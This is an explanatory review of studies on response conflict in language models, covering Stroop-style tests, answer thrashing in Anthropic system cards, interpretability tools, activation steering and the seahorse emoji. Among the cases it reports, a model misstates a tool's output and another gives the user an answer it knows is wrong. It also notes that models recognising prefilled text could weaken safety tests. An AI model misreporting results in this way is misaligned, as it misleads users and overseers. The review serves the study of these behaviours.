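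In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only "slight" improvements, according to TechRadar. In its Thinking mode, GPT-5 could do the task flawlessly by writing and running code. Patel compares this to a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the word. That comparison is reasonable if the aim is to measure inhibition, but the method doesn't matter to someone who just wants the colours named correctly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all five models the study covered, so the scores shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

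### The same conflict in plain text

Giving the task as text removes any difficulty with seeing the words. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 open-weight models in *CogBattery*, replacing the ink with a written colour label. Each model had to give the label and ignore the word. They compared the results with existing data from 521 people who had taken the ordinary timed version.

| | Models | People |
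|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, word and colour agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy, word and colour conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Answered with the word when they conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

When the word and its colour conflicted, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points for the models and only 5 for people. The competing word made up about 84% of the models' errors on these trials, compared with 56% of people's, and this share was higher than people's in all 23 model families. These errors are much more direct evidence that the word interferes than the fall in accuracy alone.

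It is less clear that the word intrudes because reading is the better-practised skill. In the text version, the required answer is also a written word, so the model has to choose between two pieces of text with different roles rather than between reading a word and seeing a colour. It might confuse those roles or misapply the instruction without having learned to prefer the competing word. Asking for the word and telling the model to ignore the label would help test the practice explanation. If errors were just as common in this reversed task, the asymmetry that Stroop found in people would be missing, and unequal practice would be a poor explanation.

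The gap was smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. On average, they answered with the word 8.9 points more often than people, compared with 33 points for all 54 models, and only four of the nine did so more often than people. Conflict reduced their accuracy by 4.3 points more than it reduced people's (95% interval −3.1 to 14.2), so they may not differ from people on this measure. But nine models is a small sample, and Hou and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between size and interference across all the models after accounting for model family.

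The comparison also leaves out timing, where most of the human effect appears. People usually get the ink colour right but take longer, and their 92.5% accuracy doesn't reflect that delay. A model that answers immediately runs through the same layers whether or not there is a conflict, so it has no comparable reaction time. Comparing 37 points with 5 therefore sets the main effect on the models against what is probably a minor part of the effect on people. The margin between the logits of the two answers would be a better counterpart to reaction time. People might also do worse on the text version than on coloured words, but Hou and colleagues didn't test them on it.

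### Larger models and harder conflicts

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied model size with a much larger set of images, testing 47 models on 4,410 questions. The tasks included the Stroop task and the flanker task, in which the model must identify a central symbol, such as an arrow, while ignoring the symbols around it. The study also used more realistic conflicts, such as a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". "Squared" versions added a second conflict to make the task harder.

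Average accuracy fell from 85% on congruent questions to 57% on incongruent ones, and from 63% to 30% in the squared versions. In the ordinary versions, conflicts in the flanker task and conflicts about visible properties, such as shape, reduced accuracy the most, by 43 to 45 points. Misleading labels on objects reduced it by 20 to 24 points. In the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, the largest models did about as well on incongruent questions as on congruent ones, while smaller models did much worse.

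On the squared versions, small models performed at chance on both types of question. Larger models did better than chance on congruent questions but worse than chance on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare adding parameters to a model with giving people more time before they must respond. With almost no time, people guess. With a little more, the irrelevant information misleads them, and after about 400 milliseconds they can mostly overcome it.

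The curves look alike, but the human curve follows one person's processing over time, while each point on the model curve is a different model. Larger models often also differ from smaller ones in their training data and image encoders. Even the largest models did not recover on the squared tasks, as people do when they have enough time.

A model can perform below chance on incongruent questions by using a superficial shortcut. If it always answers with the written word, whatever the ink colour, it will get every congruent question right and every incongruent one wrong. Wang and colleagues also argue that performance below chance rules out such shortcuts and shows that a model is genuinely processing the conflict, but it shows only that the irrelevant cue systematically influences the answer. The model may not also represent the required answer and weigh it against the cue.

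Wang and colleagues also tested models on both reading the word and naming the colour in the same images. The two scores differed by less than 5 points for 37 of 43 models, and only four models clearly favoured reading. Most of these models therefore don't show Stroop's asymmetry in their answers, though equal accuracy doesn't rule out an imbalance inside them. With labelled objects, by contrast, 35 of 47 models were better at reading the label than at naming the object. The colour results show that the strong preference for words over colours that Teker and colleagues found in CLIP is not a general property of models that accept images.

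Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion to Patel and colleagues about architecture. Cohen and colleagues built task units into their network. Transformers have no built-in task units, yet large ones can follow an instruction to ignore a word, so Wang and colleagues conclude that control can emerge from ordinary training. Wang's and Patel's results are compatible because one study asks for a single choice and the other for up to 40 answers in a row. Large models may have learned enough control to resolve a single conflict but not to keep doing so over a long list. Neither study examines the models' internals, so we can't tell from them whether training has produced something that works like a task unit.

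### A conflict that follows another conflict

People usually do better on an incongruent Stroop trial when the previous trial was also incongruent. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and conflict monitoring theory attributes it to extra attention triggered by the first conflict. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) looked for the same effect in 13 open models. Each image contained two colour words, and the model had to name the ink colours in order.

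Hu compared sequences in which an incongruent word followed a congruent one (CI) with sequences in which it followed another incongruent one (II), measuring the log-probability of the correct second colour. This was higher in II sequences for 12 of the 13 models. The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which answered every question correctly, so the task may have been too easy for it to show the effect.

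The two words never shared a colour, in spelling or in ink. This matters because people respond faster to repeated stimuli, which can look like adaptation. With six colours, this leaves 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 CI sequences and 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 II sequences. An II image also contains one more wrong colour name than a CI image, which should, if anything, make the second answer harder.

Hu points out that the first conflict may instead help by clarifying the task. Suppose the first word is RED in red ink. The answer "red" fits both reading and colour naming, so it doesn't help the model with the second word. If the first word is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only colour naming, and the model can continue the pattern. It would then do better because it had a clearer example, without measuring conflict or adjusting its attention. Starting every prompt with a worked example in which word and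 ink conflict would test this. If the benefit comes from clarifying the task, the difference between CI and II should shrink.

In the human task, a person usually sees the second word after responding to the first. Here the model receives both words in one image before it answers, so the two conflicts could affect each other before any response. Analysing the first answer as well could show whether this happens in Hu's design. If a conflict in the second word also makes the first colour more probable, the effect isn't an adjustment to an earlier trial.

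Patel and colleagues' results on long lists seem to be evidence against the idea that each conflict helps a model with the next word. If it did, accuracy should have held up well in lists where every word conflicted, but it collapsed. This evidence is only indirect, because the reported accuracies are for whole lists and don't separate the words by what came before them.

Differences in design could explain the apparent disagreement. Hu measured a small change in probability over two words, while the list experiments measured accuracy over as many as 40. A rise in the correct colour's probability from 97% to 99% would count as adaptation in Hu's data but would hardly change accuracy. In a long list, the general decline in accuracy could easily hide a benefit of that size. A 40-word list also has to repeat colours unless it uses 40 of them, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a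 previous conflict from the effect of a repeated colour.

The list results agree with Hu in one respect: at 40 words, the models did worse on mixed lists than on lists where every word conflicted. Conflict monitoring predicts a difference in this direction, because fewer conflicts should leave less attention on the ink. The simpler explanation also predicts it, because matching words make the task less clear. A fair comparison would measure the probability of the correct colour at the same position in a list, after a matching word and after a conflicting one.

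### Features for text, colour and conflict

Hu also used transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders, to examine InternVL 3.5 4B, one of the smaller models. To find features for red ink, Hu averaged each feature's activity over images whose first word was in red ink but spelled another colour, then subtracted its activity when nothing in the image was red or spelled RED. To find features for the written word RED, Hu made the same comparison with images whose first word spelled RED in another ink colour. Hu then grouped the features that became active together across layers.

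Both text and colour produced two groups of features:

| | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Written word RED | 3–15 (larger group) | 19–33 |
| Red ink | 8–11 | 19–33 (larger group) |

The text and colour groups partly overlapped in both ranges of layers, so the model represents the written word and the ink with some separate features and some shared ones. The two kinds of information could come together in the shared features, because a feature for "red" in general would respond to either the word or the ink.

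Hu suggests that the larger group of text features in the early layers mirrors how reading is more automatic than colour naming in people. But the number of features is a poor measure of strength, since a few strongly active features can affect the output more than many weak ones. The larger group of colour features in the late layers might also just reflect the model preparing to write "red", the correct answer when the ink is red. The comparison covers only one colour, so the pattern may not hold for others.

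Another group of features, in layers 24 and 25, was more active in II sequences than in CI sequences. Unlike the colour features, these were active in many unrelated contexts and had no clear interpretation. When Hu set them to zero, the model gave many more Stroop errors on the second word:

| Sequence | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent after congruent (CI) | 17.5% | 59.2% |
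| Incongruent after incongruent (II) | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features had little effect when the second word was congruent. Congruent words can't really test whether the features deal specifically with conflict, because a model that had become worse at perceiving colour or remembering the instruction could still get them right by reading. The model also sometimes wrote "ink" instead of the second colour, which it had never done before the removal, so the damage wasn't limited to choosing between two colours. Removing an equally active group of unrelated features would have shown how much of the effect was specific to these features.

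The results also cast doubt on these features as the source of conflict adaptation. If the features produced the benefit of a previous conflict, removing them should have brought the error rates in II and CI sequences close together. Instead, errors rose by 18 percentage points in II sequences and 42 in CI sequences, and the gap between them grew from 15 points to 38. The proportional rise was larger for II (8.3-fold against 3.4-fold), but the II rate started very low. Measured in log-odds, which allow for the different starting rates, the gap shrank only from 2.1 to 1.7. The features help the model name the ink colour when the word conflicts with it, but most of the advantage of a previous conflict remains without them.

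## A wrong answer learned in training against a correct calculation

In the Stroop tests, the competing answer is a word that the model can see, but a competing answer can also come from a mistake in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports on tests that the company ran before releasing the model that February. It describes cases in which the model worked out the right answer to a problem but kept writing a different one, even though it noticed the mistake. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing and saw it during training in both Opus 4.6 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.5.

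In the published example, the model had to find the area S of a triangle. Its reasoning reached the equation

−½S = −12,

which gives S = 24. The model wrote 48 and ticked it as correct. It then multiplied −12 by −2, got 24, and gave 48 as its final answer. After that it went back and forth, complained that it kept writing 48 by accident, and at one point suggested that a demon had possessed it. In the reply meant for the user, it derived S = 24 once more and then put 48 in the box for the final answer.

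The model clearly computed 24, since the number appears in the text, unlike an answer that a model withholds because of a prompt. The model can also write 24, unlike the seahorse emoji, which sends models into a similar loop because it doesn't exist.

A model whose final answer differs from its reasoning isn't necessarily thrashing. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes an open model whose reasoning named Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group and whose final answer named Fred Hager. That model had written that it wasn't completely sure, so it may have revised its answer. Opus 4.6, by contrast, repeatedly wrote that 24 was right and that it had typed 48 by mistake.

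### How a reward can attach an answer to a problem

Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with a wrong label. The label is the stored answer that the training program uses to decide the reward. For the triangle problem, the program gave a higher reward for 48 than for 24.

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and the program makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A standard rule is

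change in weights ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(attempt | problem).

R is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward on that problem. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the attempt's probability.

Suppose the model attempts the triangle problem 100 times and answers 24 in 95 attempts and 48 in five, and the program gives a reward of 1 for 48 and 0 for anything else. The average reward is 0.05, so R − b is 0.95 for each attempt that answers 48 and −0.05 for each that answers 24. Each wrong attempt therefore has 19 times as much weight as each correct one, in the opposite direction. The rule can't strengthen an answer that never occurs, so the model has to write 48 at least once. That isn't unlikely here, since doubling 24 by mistake gives 48.

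The five rewarded attempts may have little reasoning in common. One might double the result by mistake, another might misread the diagram, and a third might derive 24 and then write 48 anyway. They all share the problem statement and the final 48, so the updates strengthen the link between those two most consistently. Making the model worse at multiplication would also produce more wrong answers, but it would reduce reward on all the correctly labelled problems, whereas linking this particular problem to 48 would not. With that link, the model would keep its ability to calculate 24 while learning to answer 48.

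The rule also raises the probability of the whole attempt, including the reasoning. If the model thrashes for a page and then boxes 48, the update makes the thrashing more likely too, unless something penalises contradictory reasoning. Normally there should be no such penalty, because Anthropic tries to hide the reasoning from the part of the program that assigns rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for mistakenly exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward, an error that also affected Opus 4.6. We don't know whether the reasoning on the triangle problem was exposed.

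This explanation goes further than Anthropic's, which says only that the faulty reward "seems to have set up a conflict" between a learned answer and correct reasoning. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, using the correct label for the triangle in one copy and the wrong label in the other. They could then compare how strongly each copy favors 24 over 48 just after deriving 24. The difference would measure the interference that the wrong label causes. The published case has no such control, because the wrong label was an accident.

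### Tracing the answer back with an attribution graph

Anthropic used an attribution graph to find out where the 48 came from. Researchers first train an auxiliary network, similar to the transcoders in Hu's Stroop study, that approximates the model's computation using features for recognisable concepts. For a given text, they then calculate how much each active feature adds to the ones after it:

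contribution of feature A to feature B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B.

In the final step, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to the logit for 48 adds 3 to that logit. Researchers can follow the largest contributions backwards to see which features influenced the answer and at which words they were active. An attribution graph, unlike head attribution, includes effects that pass through several steps.

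In another case, Opus 4.6 called a tool that should have returned 491 but returned 492, and then reported that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features related to deception, so Anthropic checked whether the model had meant to mislead the user. A graph separated two competing routes to the answer. One attended to a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output. The other, which had more influence, attended to a feature for "ends in 91" in the user's message, where the model had already worked out the answer while reading the description of the program.

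Deception-related features were active on the words after the model wrote 491. Anthropic interprets this as the model copying its own earlier answer without intending to deceive anyone, then recognising that its report was false. The competing response was the correct answer to the maths problem, but it was not what the tool had returned.

In the triangle case, the graph traced the written 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. The model was inclined to answer 48 before it wrote any algebra, so a slip in the written calculation can't be the whole explanation.

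However, a model can calculate an answer while it reads, as the 491 case shows, so the "say 48" feature might come from a quick miscalculation instead of a memory. Changing the numbers in the problem so that 48 is no longer a plausible mistake would help distinguish these explanations. A model that recognises the problem by its wording should still favour 48, whereas a model that miscalculates should favour some other number.

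Anthropic analysed only this transcript this way. It doesn't report what happened to the answer when it switched the feature off, or how much support the graph showed for 24. The graph therefore suggests a source for the competing answer but doesn't measure the competition.

### Describing an activation in words

Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Anthropic made it by further training an early version of Opus 4.6. The oracle receives the residual stream at one token and writes 256 tokens about what that residual stream represents. Unlike a linear probe, it isn't limited to detecting one particular property.

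For example, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. From the activation at the line break, the oracle described a children's rhyme and predicted that the next line would mention a rabbit. It also misquoted the line and guessed that the text came from the internet between about 2015 and 2020. Its descriptions can evidently capture the general idea but include wrong or unsupported details.

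When Anthropic applied the oracle to a token in the triangle problem, its descriptions included "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48." This fits a memorised answer better than a miscalculation. But Anthropic built the oracle from an early version of the same model. If that version had already learned to answer 48, the oracle might have identified the problem from the activation and supplied the number from its own weights. An oracle built from a model that had never trained on the problem would avoid this difficulty.

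Memorisation is a more convincing explanation because the label is known to be wrong. Without that knowledge, a feature and a loosely worded description from a single transcript would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

### Memorised sequences without a wrong label

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised its explanation of thrashing. It had found thrashing in more varied situations, including on variable names in code, and concluded that both memorised answers and memorised sequences of text could cause it.

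*Answer Thrashing*, a third-party summary of the findings, describes one case in which the model tried to write the name UseDefaultIfEmpty but kept producing UseFieldNameByDefault. Both names start with "Use", and once the model has written that, the more familiar name may be the more probable continuation even if the model has just stated that it needs the other. In the summary's numerical example, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts when its reasoning gave 405 or 810.

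An earlier task, the Memo Trap in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), tested a simpler conflict of this kind. A model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but the familiar ending is "fonder". Larger models did worse in most of the model families tested at the time. Choosing "fonder" was not necessarily an error, because the model might have been planning to continue the sentence and end it with "heavy". That explanation doesn't apply to thrashing, where the model writes that it has made a mistake.

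Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts and was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate in Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Thrashing was too rare in both models to affect average performance much.

The estimate doesn't measure how likely thrashing is when a model has memorised a wrong answer. If one problem in 1,000 had a wrong label, and only those problems caused thrashing, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean the model thrashed on a tenth of the mislabelled problems. For the same reason, the lower rate in Mythos Preview might reflect better labels rather than better resistance to memorised answers.

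Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the user the right output. Occasionally it returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. The triangle transcript was worse than most of the cases Anthropic saw in the later model, because the wrong answer reached the user.

Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to be common outside training, and it saw no distressed behaviour of this kind when people tried Opus 4.6 in ordinary use. This would make sense if most cases depend on the model having memorised a wrong answer to a particular problem, because users rarely ask those problems. Giving the finished model the triangle problem would show whether it still writes 48.

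### Whether each 48 makes the next more likely

The first 48 may come from training, but it then becomes part of the model's input for the next token. Attention heads that copy words from the context could make the model more likely to write 48 again. Even a complaint about the mistake could have this effect, because it repeats the number. Anthropic reports no test of this hypothesis.

Suppose the probability of 48 at the first opportunity is 20% (odds of 0.25). If each written 48 multiplies the odds by 1.5, after four of them the odds are about 1.27 and the probability is 56%. But every 24 in the text should also give copying heads something to copy, and suppression heads like those in GPT-2 small might reduce the support for either number, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the probability of 48.

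A long run of 48s doesn't show that they reinforce each other. If the model had a fixed 70% chance of writing 48 each time, it would write it five times in a row about 17% of the time. Anthropic would also be more likely to notice and publish a transcript in which this happened.

Researchers could adapt a comparison from *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026). When a model gets a problem wrong, the study measures how often its next attempt repeats the error and compares this rate with how often the error appears among 24 independent attempts at the problem. If the model repeats an error more often when the earlier attempt is in its context, some of the repetition probably comes from that context.

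Researchers could test thrashing more directly by editing a transcript just before the model states its answer. They would replace the earlier 48s with another number, leave the calculation unchanged, and measure the margin between 24 and 48. If the margin shifted towards 24, the repetitions would be helping to sustain the error. If it didn't change, the problem statement would be the more likely source of the error each time.

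### Reversals in later models

Later system cards describe a behaviour that looks similar but probably has a different cause. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes the model repeatedly announcing a final decision about which local network addresses some code should accept, then changing it. Anthropic calls this sustained uncertainty. It was less common by the end of training than early on.

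Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) defines sustained uncertainty as committing to an answer and then changing it at least ten times. The rate exceeded 10% near the start of the later stage of Opus 4.8's training but never exceeded 4% in Opus 5's. In one example, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before settling on one.

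That model's reasoning supported both answers and didn't settle on either. In the triangle transcript, the calculation always supported 24, and only the written answer kept changing. Counting reversals would treat the two cases alike, so the much higher rates of sustained uncertainty don't suggest that thrashing became more common. A better measure would count only transcripts in which the reasoning keeps supporting one answer while the model writes another.

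### Readings of emotion

Because Opus 4.6 wrote as if it were distressed, Anthropic looked for sparse autoencoder features related to emotion. One feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. That is about 15 times the rate of thrashing implied for Opus 4.6, so even if the feature was active in every thrashing episode, those would make up only about 7% of the episodes in which it was active.

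A feature for frustration was active in some thrashing episodes, but it was also active when the model was stuck on an integral and kept deriving the useless equation I = I. Another feature responded to self-critical remarks about typing or speaking errors. Thrashing transcripts are full of such remarks, so this second feature may reflect little more than their wording.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used linear probes built from stories in which characters feel particular emotions, and averaged the readings over 40 thrashing episodes. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and then recovered.

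The timing suggests that the model registers the error as it makes it. But an average over 40 episodes can hide large differences between them, and readings during the rest of an episode may come from the angry text the model is writing. Anthropic cautions that the probes detect the emotions of any character in the text, not only the assistant's. Presenting the same transcript to the model as a story about someone else would show how much of the pattern comes from the words.

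Anthropic has found that adding these emotion vectors to a model's activations can change its behaviour, so they do more than label the tone of a passage. But a rise in the readings doesn't show that two answers are in conflict, because "frustrated" and "desperate" also rose in Mythos Preview when a broken tool returned nothing over 847 attempts, and no memorised answer was involved. Anthropic doesn't treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

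Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances of the model about its own welfare. The model described thrashing as a possible source of negative experience. One instance said that, if it has experiences at all, the bad ones might come from a "conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do".

The interviewed instances had no memory of the triangle episode, so this self-report shows only how the model interprets a description of thrashing. Anthropic had shown some of the instances drafts of the system card, the model's constitution (a statement of the values it should have), or both, so the answer may have drawn on Anthropic's account. The Mythos Preview card also warns that self-reports in general may repeat phrases from training data, display emotions that training rewarded, or follow the framing of the question. The interview can help Anthropic decide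 which behaviours to investigate, but finding out whether a learned answer overrode a correct calculation requires measurements from the episode itself.

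## Prefilled words, steered activations and an emoji that does not exist

While thrashing over the triangle problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it kept giving the wrong answer by accident. It may have found the mistake by reading its own text, which contained both the calculation and the wrong answer. Or it may have compared the answer with activations from before it wrote the answer, which a reader can't see. Experiments that force an output on a model help distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers know where the unwanted words came from.

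### A word placed in the model's reply

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use their earlier activations to disown a word they didn't choose. Each model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and was asked what word it thought of. Lindsey prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

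In the main condition, Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. To obtain the vector, he recorded the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words).

With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 apologised less often and more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", making up a reason. In one case it gave a reason and then backed away from it as too strange. Lindsey counted such replies as claims of intention, which makes the effect look somewhat larger.

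The controls suggest that both the content and the position of the vector matter. Lindsey compared the apology rate with two baselines, one with no vector and one with the vector for an unrelated word, and measured the reduction from the lower of the two. Adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, on the question about whether the word was an accident, did not have a similar effect. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence.

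The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1 it peaked just over halfway through the network and extended over a range of layers. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest reduction across five strengths and many layers, with 50 trials per setting. A rate from 50 trials has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so choosing the best setting probably exaggerates the smaller effects in the other models.

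A model could make this judgement by working out afresh how likely it would have been to say "bread" after reading the sentence. It could also refer back to the prediction it made just before the reply. Lindsey suggests that attention heads might do this by matching the two words:

match = q(written word) · k(predicted word).

Attention heads already compute products of this kind to decide where to attend, so a low match could signal that the word was not the model's own. This is only a candidate mechanism, and Lindsey did not identify the heads.

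The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on activations from before the prefilled word, not only on the text, but this doesn't mean that the model uses a stored prediction. Because the vector changed the activations on the sentence, a model that estimated the likelihood of "bread" afresh would also have produced a higher estimate. Copying the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out, since a model may copy words accurately while representing their meaning differently. Changing the activations only at the last position before the reply, where the model predicts its first word, would be more informative.

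A prefilled word such as "bread" appears in the reply even if its logit was far below that of every sensible answer. The text then differs from the model's prediction, but the prefilled word and the predicted word never competed for the output.

Prefill detection also matters for safety testing, because testers often write part of a model's reply themselves. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that the tests could be less valid if a model recognises such insertions and acts on them.

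### Self-correction while the steering continues

A prefill puts the wrong words into a reply once, whereas steering can push a model towards them at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards unrelated topics. They used one sparse autoencoder feature at a time, with its strength set so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Weak steering had little effect and very strong steering produced gibberish. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the replies and counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started again.

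In one example, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it explained probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and tried again. The first explanation scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the correction did not remove all the effects of steering.

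Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. The correction improved the answer in about half of these, or 3.8% of all replies. The rate of successful corrections was similar (3.6% of 278 replies) when the steering vectors came from Wikipedia articles instead of sparse autoencoders. It was below 1% in the other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters.

McKenzie and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of model size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the largest model at layer 33 of 80, because this produced clearer results, but steered three of the others about 60% of the way through. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to counteract it.

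No model started again in 7,892 replies without steering, but those replies scored 91 out of 100 on average, so they contained little to correct. This control shows that the models don't start again for no reason. It doesn't show whether they detect the steering or just the off-topic text.

To separate the effect of off-topic text from that of steering, McKenzie and colleagues switched steering off and prefilled Llama-3.3-70B's replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered ones. The model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering, it started again in only 2–3% of cases, and about half the corrections worked. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering seems to make the problem harder for the model to detect and to fix.

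### The features involved

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features that contribute to self-correction by comparing replies paired with their own questions and replies paired with the wrong questions. They selected 26 features whose activity differed and set them to zero during steering. As a control, they did the same to random features that were active about as often and as strongly. They also told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

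| Condition in Llama-3.3-70B | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Told to stop if off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features prevented about a quarter of the restarts, so the features contribute to self-correction, but most of it remains without them. Some of their automatically generated labels, such as "Hesitation and uncertainty markers", suggest a connection with mistakes, but others concern document formatting or formal acknowledgements. About half of the features were no more active on off-topic pairs than on matched ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a circuit for detecting errors.

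They also tested the features on 20 new questions and report that removing them reduced successful corrections by 30–45%. The numbers are too small to support this. There were about 12 successful corrections in 239 replies with steering alone and nine in 238 with all 26 features removed, a reduction of about a quarter. Removing only eight features left seven successful corrections, but a difference of two could easily be chance.

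The selected features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of replies that the model later corrected as in replies that were good from the start. This might reflect the off-topic text itself rather than a process that leads to correction. A better comparison would use replies that went equally far off topic but that the model never corrected.

The instruction to stay on topic made restarts four times as common but did not increase the proportion that worked. Similarly, training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it start again more often, but its corrections were no more successful. Phrases such as "wait, that's not right" are therefore weak evidence of how well a model monitors its output.

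### Why a correction can last

After a restart, the steering still pushes the model towards the unrelated topic, but the model doesn't drift off again because the new text makes on-topic words more likely. Suppose the question gives an on-topic word a margin of 2 over an off-topic one, and steering subtracts 3. The margin is −1, so the model goes off topic. If a few correct sentences then add 2, the margin becomes 1, and the model stays on topic under the same steering.

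McKenzie and colleagues tested how much this explains, using 447 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B had corrected itself. They kept steering on throughout and scored how relevant the continuation was. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's own correction, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement, and that either the wording of the correction or some internal process might explain the rest.

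Selection could also explain part of the difference. The 447 replies were chosen because their corrections had succeeded, whereas the continuations in the other conditions were new and included failures. A fairer test would restart generation just after the model writes that it made a mistake, keep the steering on, and score every new continuation. An average still well above 30 would be better evidence that the correction itself helps the model resist the steering.

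Steering creates competition between the continuation the question supports and the one the added vector supports, but that vector comes from the experimenter.

### An answer that has no token

Some language models claim that there is a seahorse emoji and then fail to produce it. Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, doesn't include one. The heise online article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that ChatGPT switched between yes and no and offered various wrong emojis, while Gemini and Meta AI answered that no such emoji exists.

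In a 2025 post quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Theia Vogel suggests that models may treat a seahorse emoji as real because many people believe it exists. They may also generalize from the many other sea animals that have emojis. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

A false belief explains why a model says yes, but not why it then writes a fish or a horse. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits Brian Huang with an explanation that concerns the last step of the network. To write "hello", a model has to build a vector similar to the unembedding row for "hello". To write an emoji, it builds something like the sum of an object and "emoji". The earlier layers can combine "seahorse" and "emoji" in the same way, but no row of the unembedding matrix represents the result. The output step can only choose existing tokens, so it selects the one that fits best.

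A simplified example with three dimensions, for sea animals, horses and emojis, shows how this works. Suppose the model's final vector is (1, 0.8, 1.5). These unembedding rows would then give the following logits:

| Token | Row | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3.3 |

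If a seahorse emoji existed, it would easily be the most likely output, but it doesn't, so the model writes the fish emoji. Real emojis often take several tokens, so the model may start writing an emoji before it has to choose the animal. It still can't write a seahorse, because no sequence of tokens produces one. If this account is right, the logit lens should show words related to seahorses and emojis in the middle layers, before another animal becomes the top prediction in the final layers.

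The fish then becomes part of the model's input. It follows text introducing a seahorse, so the model can detect the mismatch and write a correction. But the model still has no token for a seahorse emoji, and if it continues to treat the emoji as real, the next attempt will fail too. In one run, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b identified its output as a dolphin and then suggested the dolphin again. The loop can end if the model treats its repeated failures as evidence that the emoji doesn't exist.

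### Competition and failed expression

In the example, the fish and horse emojis have similarly high logits only because each partly matches the model's target output, a seahorse, so the similarity does not reflect competition between two answers. If we removed the fish, the model would write the horse. With the false statement about Poland, by contrast, weakening the components that promote Warsaw makes London more likely, because London has its own token and support.

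Adding a row for a seahorse emoji to the unembedding matrix would test this more directly. If the missing token is the whole problem, the model should choose the new token with no other change to its weights. When responses compete, the required answer already has a token, so adding another would not help.

Competition may still occur earlier in the reply, when the model answers whether the emoji exists and may have some support for both "yes" and "no". The later failure to write the emoji can be explained without a competing answer.

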